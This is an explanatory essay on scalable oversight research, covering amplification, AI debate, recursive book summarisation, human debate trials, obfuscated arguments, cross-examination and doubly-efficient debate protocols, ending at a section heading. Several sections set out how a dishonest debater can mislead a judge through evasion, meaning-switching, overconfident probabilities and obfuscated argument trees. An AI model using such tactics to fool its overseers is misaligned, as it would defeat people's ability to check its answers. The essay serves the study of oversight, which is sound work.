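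Debate can be much shallower than amplification, however. Two statements are enough to settle which of 1,000 holiday destinations is best if the judge can compare any pair. In amplification, H might split the list in half, ask for the best destination in each half and compare the two, which takes about ten levels. More generally, debate can still work when no human would think to ask the important subquestion. Irving and colleagues suggest that amplification could gain the same advantage if the questioner were trained as an opponent who tries to reveal inconsistencies in the answers.

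Debate also appears to require less of the model. If X can answer every subquestion correctly, it can play an honest Bob by comparing its own answers with Alice's. The reverse isn't true, because Bob might notice that one of Alice's ten subanswers is false without being able to answer the other nine. But when neither debater can tell which subanswer is false, an amplified model may well learn the same error. This problem became clearer once human debaters ran into it.

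### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the largest early test with real people, combined both recursive schemes to train GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into passages, the model summarised the passages, and then it summarised groups of summaries until one was left. People wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read each book in full would have cost over fifty times as much per example.

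The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen, and two people read each one. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries, and over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that compound from one level to the next. The raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so they could not detect mistakes already in that text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater one level up would have to mark a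 summary as accurate if it repeated this error.

A critic who had read the chapter could trace this error back to the passage in a few steps, just as Bob would. An omission from a summary is harder to trace. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds slowly through details that are each too small to mention but together form a major theme. Every answer in the tree may be accurate and the final summary may still miss the theme because of how the task was decomposed.

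More training at the higher levels did not help. Models trained only on the first group of passages and its summary did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last of the large whole-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues also never trained a single model to summarise a whole book directly. They ran the whole tree each time, which is feasible for a novel, so the experiment did not test whether a model can replace a tree too large to run.

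### Later evidence

Smaller experiments suggest that decomposition helps language models. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* reports that breaking arithmetic problems into pieces let GPT-3 solve ones it could not solve directly. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, published in 2023, found that when models work through subquestions, their stated reasoning more accurately reflects how they reach their answers. This matters to an overseer who reads the reasoning, but it does not show that the subanswers are true.

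Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether evaluation keeps getting easier when people evaluate evaluations. They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions. Other participants compared two of the answers and wrote a critique with their own answer. Others compared two critiques, and at a third level, participants compared those comparisons. The researchers then repeated this with harder questions and with answers and critiques by Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the percentage of questions the human participants got right.

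| Material | No help | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, human answers | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| English, human answers | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Maths, answers by the 72B model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, answers by the 7B model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

Part of the gain comes from extra work, since a third-level judgement takes about seven times the effort of one answer. A majority vote among seven independent answers reached 85.9% on the first set of maths questions. With AI material, accuracy fell at the third level, but by only two or three questions in 64. The models themselves gained little from critiques in maths, where the 72B model scored 63.3% alone and 64.1% at the second level. Participants could see the question and all the earlier material at every level, whereas H sees only the top of the tree.

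A chain of overseers has the further problem that every step must succeed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a process in which each AI model, once overseen, oversees a stronger one. The chances of success multiply, so five steps with a 90% chance each have only a 59% chance of all succeeding. Smaller steps are each safer, but more of them are needed. With debate as the method of oversight, Engels and colleagues calculate a success rate of 51.7% when the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score ten points out of eleven. The rate falls further as the gap widens. The calculation does not allow for later correction of a failed step, which Leike and colleagues had hoped for.

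Other researchers have kept amplification's training loop without the decomposition. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a small Qwen3 model was trained repeatedly on curated outputs from its predecessors. By the fifth generation it solved more than twice as many planning problems as the original in every domain tested, and it found much longer plans. A model can therefore improve by training on its own work if something outside it picks out the good results. But picking them out requires the ability to tell good work from bad, which amplification is supposed to supply. The paper warns that when users make the selection indirectly, through what they do with a deployed model, they create an implicit reward that developers may find difficult to control.

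Developers do not appear to rely on any of these schemes yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reported no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

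## 2019 to 2020: human debates and the discovery of obfuscated arguments

Language models in 2019 still could not hold a serious debate in words, so a team at OpenAI had people play the debaters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first six months of this work. Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means that worked. A developer who trains a model according to how good its answers look to a layperson can expect lazy and wrong answers, as can an employer who pays a physicist on that basis. The team was looking for rules under which honesty would be the better strategy.

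The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team gave up on a puzzle about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

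The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. From then on, the team mostly debated among themselves, looked for the trick that had let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to block it. Barnes later said on the podcast AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this (Filan, 2021).

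### Rules against evasion, looping and ambiguity

Dishonest players dodged questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest player asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections players had answered.

The team therefore imposed a structure. Each player supports an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round deals with a single disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, by which time the dispute should be narrow. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the other rules that followed. Some dishonest arguments consisted of true claims that together were misleading, so players can also dispute whether the claims support the answer.

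Another trick was to raise the same question repeatedly so that the debate never reached anything the judge could assess. The team responded by deducting a small part of a debater's score each time they chose which claim to pursue. An honest player who knows where the flaw lies recovers the points by reaching it, whereas a dishonest player who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds no flaw. Barnes explained to Filan that the debaters know which claim to pursue, while the judge could only guess.

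The debates needed a separate scoring rule for probability estimates. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest player says 98% while the dishonest player says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest player wins 98 times out of 100. The team switched to a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes so heavily that the dishonest player's two losses outweigh the 98 wins.

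Ambiguity was harder to deal with. One dishonest player argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which makes the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the air no longer displaces any, so the total is unchanged and nothing spills. If it means the ice and air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. Whichever part of the argument the honest player attacked, the opponent could switch to the meaning that made that part true. The limit of 250 characters per argument left little room to explain the switch to someone who already found displacement confusing.

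The solution was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of Alice whenever she makes a statement, and Bob may question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument Bob plans to attack. Suppose he asks several copies whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If they consistently say it doesn't, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling, and if they consistently say it does, he attacks the claim about displacement. If they disagree, he quotes two contradictory replies to the judge, who reads nothing else of the questioning.

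Because no one can save a copy of a human player, the players told each other in advance how they would answer. When a reply came as a surprise, they went back and replayed the debate from the earlier statement. This depended on good faith, since a losing player could keep asking to go back.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also expands what debate can settle in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. In the halving protocol for PSPACE, Alice writes down the complete state of a computer's memory at the midpoint of the computation. If the memory holds 2¹⁰⁰ bits, she can only describe it vaguely, and she can fill in the details differently depending on which half Bob attacks, like the player who used two meanings of "the iceberg".

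Suppose Alice claims that the jigsaw of 2¹⁰⁰ pieces has a solution. If Bob asks her for two neighbouring pieces, she can invent a pair that fits. So he asks one saved copy of Alice which piece lies in a certain position and another copy which piece lies beside it. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so their replies must come from one layout that Alice fixed in advance. If the copies reply at random instead, Bob can expose this by asking the same question several times. If the jigsaw has no solution, every layout contains neighbours that don't fit. Bob leads the judge to such a pair, and the judge compares the two pieces.

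Barnes and colleagues credit the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1990 that a weak verifier who questions two provers separately can check any problem in NEXP.

The judge's task remains small, but honest Alice has to know where 2¹⁰⁰ pieces go, and honest Bob has to find the one bad pair among them. Bob must also predict what the copies will say, which is reasonable if he is the same model as Alice. Even then, Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because each debater would have to coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. The result further extends the 2018 theorem and makes the assumption of unlimited computing power more demanding.

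### Arguments that neither debater can fault

That assumption also began to matter in the human debates. Barnes played both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. As the honest player, she was sure that without friction the water would travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest player, she used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the faulty step. The team wanted judges to decide on one small claim instead of choosing between the two arguments, since laypeople are poor at weighing whole arguments in a field they don't understand.

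By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had given the name "obfuscated argument" to an argument that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can find the flaw. It has so many steps, and so few wrong ones, that a search is unlikely to find an error. The honest debater's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being false. Irving and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that perfect play might take too much computation. The human debates suggested that dishonest players could create this problem deliberately, in ordinary language, and for every physics question the team was studying.

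Suppose Alice has to defend the false claim that a 300-page contract protects the client from price rises. She looks for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the contract did protect the client, and that has about an even chance of being true given that it doesn't. One candidate is "the definitions leave no room for extra charges." The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to help her if it is false and everyone accepts it. She then claims both that the definitions leave no room for extra charges and that, if so, the contract protects the client.

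Bob, a lawyer who has seen many contracts from this supplier, is sure that the client is not safe. At least one of Alice's claims must be false, but he can't tell from experience which. When he attacks one, she splits it in the same way. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has gathered so many false assumptions that the rest is easy to prove.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and read "⇒" as "implies". Alice picks a statement A that neither player can settle and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Together these give F, and exactly one of them is false. To defend any claim X after that, she picks another unsettled statement B and claims B ⇒ X and (B ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If X is true, so are both of these. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. If Alice uses B to defend A and another statement, C,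 to defend A ⇒ F, four claims support F:

| What is actually the case | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false, B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true, C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each level doubles the number of claims, so after twenty levels there are 1,048,576, and only one is false. Every inference from one level to the next is valid, so Bob cannot object to the structure. If the judge checks a thousand claims at random, the chance of finding the false one is about one in a thousand. The logarithmic score still favours Bob on average, because Alice is slightly too confident about each claim, but his expected advantage is a few millionths of a point per debate, which is too small to detect with any feasible number of human judgements.

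An argument can work this way even when both players know the exact answer to the main question. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem where the players know the total for a long range but can only estimate the count in each half. Alice adds 1,000 to the true total and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 500 too high, well within the error of the estimates. Bob picks a half at random. After ten rounds the excess is about one, and after a few more Alice is probably defending a correct count.

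### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, which nobody had yet factored. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and RSA-2048 fails. He supports the test with a proof in two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that every number that fails the test is composite.

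Alice replies with a case split. If the number were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. She picks a number X in that range, such that the smaller factor is about equally likely to lie on either side, and claims that there is no factor below X and none between X and the square root. (Barnes and Christiano leave out the square root, but the example needs it. The larger factor always lies above the square root, so without that limit Bob would know which half to attack.)

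Bob knows from his test that one half is false, but he has to admit that he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could factor the number, since about a thousand such answers would narrow the range down to the factor itself. Alice can then claim that his proof must also contain a mistake, though she can't tell where. As both arguments unfold, the judge sees a series of small claims. All the claims in Bob's proof are true, and so are almost all of those in Alice's argument, such as "no number in this short interval divides RSA-2048", which is false only in the extremely rare case where the interval contains the factor.

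Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor would be hardly any evidence. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that rest on a blind search. A reader asked why the judge could not simply verify all of Bob's proof. That seems feasible here because, as Barnes told Filan, the proof is not very long. But Barnes and Christiano pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years, and they expected arguments in less tidy fields to be harder to tell apart.

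In 2025 Barnes described the difference more precisely in the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would know which branch of a faulty primality proof to follow, but they have no similar way to tell where a factor lies. So it matters whether the debaters' own concepts match the way the argument divides into parts, as well as how long the argument is.

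### What the judge sees

Suppose the judge faces an argument with many steps. Alice says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the conclusion. Bob says there is probably a flaw, though he can't find it. Checking individual steps rarely shows who is right, because all of them are correct if Alice is honest and almost all are correct even if she is dishonest. A judge who trusts such arguments will accept false conclusions, but rejecting them all means turning away honest players who have no shorter argument. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always regarded this as a problem of completeness, because ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated preserves soundness.

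The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano show one that already contained around 30 claims with less than half of its tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, the honest player put the probability of each claim at about 100%, and the opponent never went below 96%. If the honest player says 99.9% and the opponent says 96%, a logarithmic score favours the honest player only when the judge is about 99% sure of the claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask of a judge. Yet doubts of this size are enough to defeat the argument, because if each of 30 claims independently had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 29%.

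Another honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, but only one branch was complete. The honest player would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one claim in the middle, because the player hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The player had the right answer but would have had to rebuild part of the argument to include every force on the ice.

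A judge may struggle to spot obfuscation by checking whether an argument differs from how the debater reached the answer, because honest experts also often have to replace their shortcuts with steps a layperson can follow. A reader suggested that the honest player could open a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the expert's reasons would be hard to defend. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another won't, but have no further reason to give the judge.

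The evidence for obfuscated arguments is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had built several, looked them over and become convinced, but that the finding was "really not very solid". Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She also doubted that failing to reproduce the problem with people would be very reassuring, because people rarely argue this way, while a model trained on debate might become good at it.

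By 2025 she had doubts about the recipe too. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she said that it plausibly does not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest players in the trials may also have used poor tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that one bad claim would not undermine the whole argument. Irving replied that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate still needs.

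### From PSPACE to MA

Barnes and Christiano expected real debaters to have limited computing power. They had hoped that a model's clever internal representations would still let it handle problems whose full written argument is exponentially long. The debaters would spell out only the disputed parts, and the judge could trust the rest. They came to think that this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can essentially trust only answers to problems in MA, the class of problems for which a checker who may toss coins can verify a written solution.

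Barnes outlined the reasoning to Filan. When an argument holds only if every step is true and Bob has no idea where the flaw is, he chooses branches at random, so a coin could replace him without any loss to the judge. Alice's way of answering is a program of manageable size, so she could hand it over for a checker to run on randomly chosen branches, which is the kind of check that MA allows. Barnes said that the equivalence is less clear when an argument offers alternatives, so that some steps may fail without harm, and that she had given up on doing the proofs well. The conclusion is therefore an analogy with complexity theory rather than a proven result like the PSPACE theorem.

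In practice, this means random checks must be enough to expose a bad argument. A thousand random checks will almost certainly find an error if one step in a hundred is wrong, but will almost certainly find none if only one in a million is. An argument is therefore trustworthy if it is short enough to search, or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

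A reader proposed that both players write out their complete arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. The team agreed that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debates. But the players can write only as much as they have time for, so their arguments can be only polynomially long. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) lets a judge check such arguments with little work. In prover-estimator debate (2025), Bob gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

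Iterated amplification has the same difficulty. Its version of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that contains questions the model cannot answer. Suppose H wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks X about one short interval after another. X learns to reply that the interval contains no factor, which is right almost every time, and H combines the replies and concludes that the number is prime. Unless we unpack the whole tree of questions, we cannot always distinguish it from one that leads to a true answer. Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano mostly expected developers to eventually use something closer to amplification. They studied debate because it is easier to try with people. A tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who don't know the whole context, but a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

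### Knowledge without an affordable argument

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, and generalising from data, as a birdwatcher does when identifying a distant bird by the way it flies. A debate consists of reasoning steps, so it can do little to test a belief that came from examples.

Suppose Alice has learned from thousands of physics problems that arguments about energy go wrong less often than arguments about forces. If Bob challenges her, she can only reply that this has been true of the problems she has seen. In theory, they could settle the dispute by repeatedly splitting her training data in half, as in the prime-counting debate. But a trained model doesn't store the examples it learned a rule from. Neither debater would know how well the rule did on any particular part of the data,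 and they would have to go through all of it again for every such dispute.

An expert's intuition may be sound even when the expert can't write out an argument for it in a reasonable time. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident, but Barnes and Christiano think they could much less often show a layperson, step by step and in a reasonable time, why 90% is right. The expert's concepts compress a great deal of experience. An argument that does without them is longer, and the expert has no intuition about its parts, so the expert may not notice an error in it. Even if the expert would notice, the judge still needs a reason to believe that. An extreme case, which Barnes attributes to Christiano, is unsupervised translation. A model trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated sentences, may translate a phrase correctly because of countless small regularities in both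 languages, and no short chain of reasoning leads from these to the translation.

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed extracting what a model has learned from its data once, in a form that people can read, assess and use. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos stands on snow, but some in the new, unlabelled photos stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn to identify huskies by the many white pixels in the lower half of the picture, and it will then mislabel the ones on grass.

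Under the proposal, a computer searches for a set of written instructions, z, that helps people label the photos. People judge how plausible the instructions are before they see any labels. They also judge how likely each label y is for its photo x if the instructions are correct. Models learn to imitate both judgements, so that the search can run without a person at every step. It looks for the z that maximises

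log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photos. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" fit the labelled photos equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, so it wins. They then use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The network never has to guess how a rule carries over from snow to grass, because people have made that step. In a debate about physics, the players could likewise look up what z says about energy and forces, and they would no longer need to argue about the training data.

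It is difficult to choose what z should be. A text containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear what instructions could teach someone to predict how proteins fold. Another option is a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron responds to dogs' ears", but people would need to understand the notes well enough to tell whether they are true. Barnes also pointed out to Filan that the instruction "copy the output of this large network" would score very well on the labelled data without teaching people anything. People would have to give that instruction a low enough prior that a more informative z could score higher overall.

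If z is too large to read, people might consult it through debate or amplification, but then obfuscated arguments can return. Partly for this reason, Christiano moved away from his early idea of a huge z accessed through another model. He wrote in the discussion of his post that the plan "seems really hard", that it may in some sense only restate the original problem, and that z probably has to look much like the weights of a network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) reports that Irving reached a similar view that year, and suggests that the proposal may then turn into interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. Barnes herself called the proposal "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and none of these later discussions supplies an algorithm.

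Progress on obfuscated arguments would not fill this gap, because a model may know things for which it has no argument that humans could understand. A protocol that could recognise when debaters know which branch is flawed would still let judges trust some honest arguments that are both long and fragile, as Barnes noted in 2025.

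## 2023 to 2024: debate in which the honest side needs only polynomial time

If an argument is short enough to write out in full, an opponent who can check every step will find any flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this in the debate protocols of their 2023 paper, where a task consists of steps of ordinary computation and steps of human judgement. In the simplest version, the honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires, and the judge checks a single step.

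The new protocols avoid exponential work by excluding the tasks that require it. The 2018 theorem covers tasks where T may be exponential. When T is exponential, the honest side would still need exponential work under the new protocols, because its work grows in line with T. The protocols are practical only when T is polynomial, and Li and colleagues accordingly write that doubly-efficient debate solves "a more limited class of problems".

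### Limits on the honest side only

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set three limits on a protocol: P_time for the honest debaters' time, V_time for the judge's time, and q for the number of human judgements. The honest player must win with probability above one half even against opponents with unlimited computing time. A protocol is doubly efficient if P_time is polynomial in the length of the problem, V_time grows at most linearly with that length and the length of one oracle question, and q grows more slowly than the problem's length or, ideally, stays constant.

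In 2018, Irving and colleagues left open whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Under a doubly-efficient protocol, an honest player has enough computing power to refute every lie, including lies that took far more to construct.

During training, q measures how much human input one debate needs, because only the judge consults real people. After training, the debate still takes place, but without humans, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The theorems guarantee that the honest side has a winning strategy it can carry out in polynomial time, but not that training will find it.

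The table lists the bounds. O(T log T) means at most some fixed multiple of T log T, and O(1) means at most some number that does not depend on T. S is the memory the task needs, l is the length of one question to the oracle, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
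| Pointing to one error | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Judgements that vary | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |
| Alice supplies a solution, fixed judgements | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Alice supplies a solution, varying judgements | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

### From halving to pointing

In the halving protocol, a game from 2018, Alice writes down midpoint states and Bob names false halves. A task of a million steps takes 20 rounds. Honest Alice carries out the task once. Honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, so he runs a million steps in the first round, half a million in the second, and fewer than two million in total.

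The judge checks only one step, with at most a few human judgements, but also has to read all 20 states. This is quick only if the task needs little memory. In the meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn, each state would include the text of the studies collected so far, and the judge would have to read 20 versions of it. Even so, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best known protocol with one prover takes the judge longer, with time proportional to S² instead of S, apart from logarithmic factors.

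In the second protocol, the judge does not have to read every step. Alice writes out all the steps of the task, and Bob gives the number of one step he believes is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step is a matter of judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose the caffeine plan admits only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks. Alice reports that caffeine helps, but following the plan correctly gives the opposite answer. Bob follows the plan himself and compares his record with hers. Alice's first entry that differs from his must be wrong, because everything it depends on is the same in both records. It might be her decision to keep a trial that lasted only four weeks. Bob points to this entry, and the judge looks up how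 long the trial lasted. Bob should not point to Alice's pooled result, because it follows correctly from the studies she kept, even though it is false.

Extra computing power does not help Alice here. Every complete record that ends in a false answer contains a wrong entry, and Bob will find it by comparison wherever she puts it. She also cannot use an obfuscated argument, because the whole record is short enough for Bob to check.

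This protocol is formally a debate with cross-examination, since the judge reads only selected parts of what Alice wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that separate copies of a language model are easy to obtain, because developers can run the model several times or remove the earlier messages from its context. If the disputed output is a contract, a rater would read a fixed number of sentences to produce one training label, however long the contract is.

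### When people disagree

Both protocols assume that every question has one human answer. If the oracle answers at random because people disagree, a step of the task may have a different result each time it is run. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had no natural protocol for such random simulations, because Alice could report a long run of lucky outcomes.

In the new protocol, Alice claims that the instructions produce "yes" with probability at least 2/3. At each of the T steps, in order, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the record is 1. She then asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.

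For example, suppose Alice says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. The two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.55, which add up to 1.17, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.17. This is below 0.75, so the study is recorded as flawed and dropped from the plan. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is too, and the other player cannot control it.

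Alice can now lie only about the probabilities. If Bob thinks one is wrong, he can abort the debate at that step. The judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never aborts, the last bit of the record determines who wins. The honest player wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict raises this to about 99%.

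### How sensitive the result may be

Alice could still shade every probability slightly in her favour, by too little for the judge to detect at any one step. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict the theorem to tasks where this cannot happen. They call a set of instructions M "K-Lipschitz" at the oracle 𝒪 if, for every input x and every other oracle 𝒪′,

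|P[M with 𝒪 gives 1] − P[M with 𝒪′ gives 1]| < K × (largest difference between 𝒪 and 𝒪′ on any question),

where the difference on a question is the gap between the two probabilities of a "yes". If K is 5 and people's answers shift by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance that the task ends in "yes" shifts by less than five points.

The paper contrasts two ways to summarise a survey. The average of the answers barely changes when a few people's answers are slightly uncertain, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd depends on every answer. Suppose 1,000 people would all certainly say "no", so the count is zero, which is even. If each of them instead had a 0.1% chance of saying "yes", the count would be odd 43% of the time. K, which measures this sensitivity, is 1,000 for this task, the same as the number of people.

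The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with K² because small errors take many samples to detect. Telling 75% from 74% takes about a hundred times as many judgements as telling 75% from 65%. If the result is ten times as sensitive, the judge must detect errors a tenth as large and needs a hundred times as many judgements. People could carry out the task themselves with at most T judgements, so the protocol can save human time only if K is well below the square root of T. With a million steps, K would have to be far below 1,000. Every task satisfies the condition for some K of about T, but with K that large the protocol needs far more judgements than doing the task by hand.

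This restriction has some justification. Li and colleagues argue that we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements at every step and would collapse if one of them changed. Some fragile tasks are also easy to make sturdier by asking several people and taking the majority, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If five people vote on each of the 1,000 answers in the survey, K falls from 1,000 to about 9, while the number of judgements rises only to 5,000. But this works only where most people agree. When opinion is evenly divided, the majority of five is nearly twice as sensitive to a small shift in opinion as a single answer.

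### Twenty million answers to one question

The bound O(K²) hides a very large constant. The 2023 version of the paper, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192d² log 100 answers after Bob aborts. For K = 1, d is 150, and with the natural logarithm the number is

192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

These answers all address the one question in dispute, and at a minute each they would take one person about 166 years of full-time work. People who carried out the instructions directly would need at most T judgements and would get the right answer with probability above 2/3. With these constants, the protocol saves human time only on tasks that need more than about 20 million judgements, which is more than any meta-analysis needs.

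The number is so large because the judge must measure opinion very precisely. For K = 1, Alice loses if her probability differs from the observed share by 1/600 or more, about a sixth of a percentage point. Each honest player also has to estimate the probability at every step from 192d² log(100T) simulated answers. For a task of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million simulated answers per step and 50 billion in all. A model that could state the probability directly would avoid this sampling, but honest Alice's estimate should still be within 1/1,200 of the true probability.

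The constants are not optimised, because the proof uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, would cut the judge's 19.9 million answers to about 3.3 million. The computer-checked proof that accompanies the paper has different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which documents that proof, explains that it shows in Lean that the protocol is correct and measures computation only by oracle queries. The computer-checked version also takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the players. Announcing it in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

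The theorem therefore holds, but it establishes only how the required resources grow with the size of the task. For a given K, the number of human answers is the same whether the task has a billion steps or a trillion. Anyone running such a debate would have to accept looser tolerances and then show separately that the errors these allow do not change the result.

### When Alice has to find the plan

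In the protocols so far, both players start from explicit instructions, but more often a user will just ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave the method to the model. In the last protocol, Alice first produces a solution, which complexity theorists call a witness. In this example, it would be a plan for the meta-analysis with a justification for each part. The instructions are then to check that every part of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and to carry out the plan. The players debate whether Alice's solution passes, using the pointing protocol if human answers are fixed and the coin-tossing protocol if they vary.

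With fixed answers, the protocol covers every problem in NP, and with varying answers every problem in MA, provided that K is small. In both cases the checker may also consult human judgement. This fits the informal conclusion about MA that Barnes and Christiano reached in 2020. The honest debater's cost is about the same as in the earlier protocols. (For fixed answers the theorem gives O(T), although its proof refers back to the pointing protocol, which takes O(T log T).)

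These time limits exclude the search for the solution, because the theorems assume that honest Alice already has it. Searching through all possible plans could take exponential time, and if she can't find a good one, she will lose even when caffeine does help. Honest Bob has an easier job because he doesn't need a plan. If the claim is false, every plan Alice could offer fails somewhere, so he only has to check the one she gives him.

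The missing search is often tolerable because oversight usually begins after a model has produced something. For example, a model that has drafted a contract can submit it as part of its solution. But the model must also supply a justification that people could check, which may be harder to produce than the contract itself.

### What the guarantee requires

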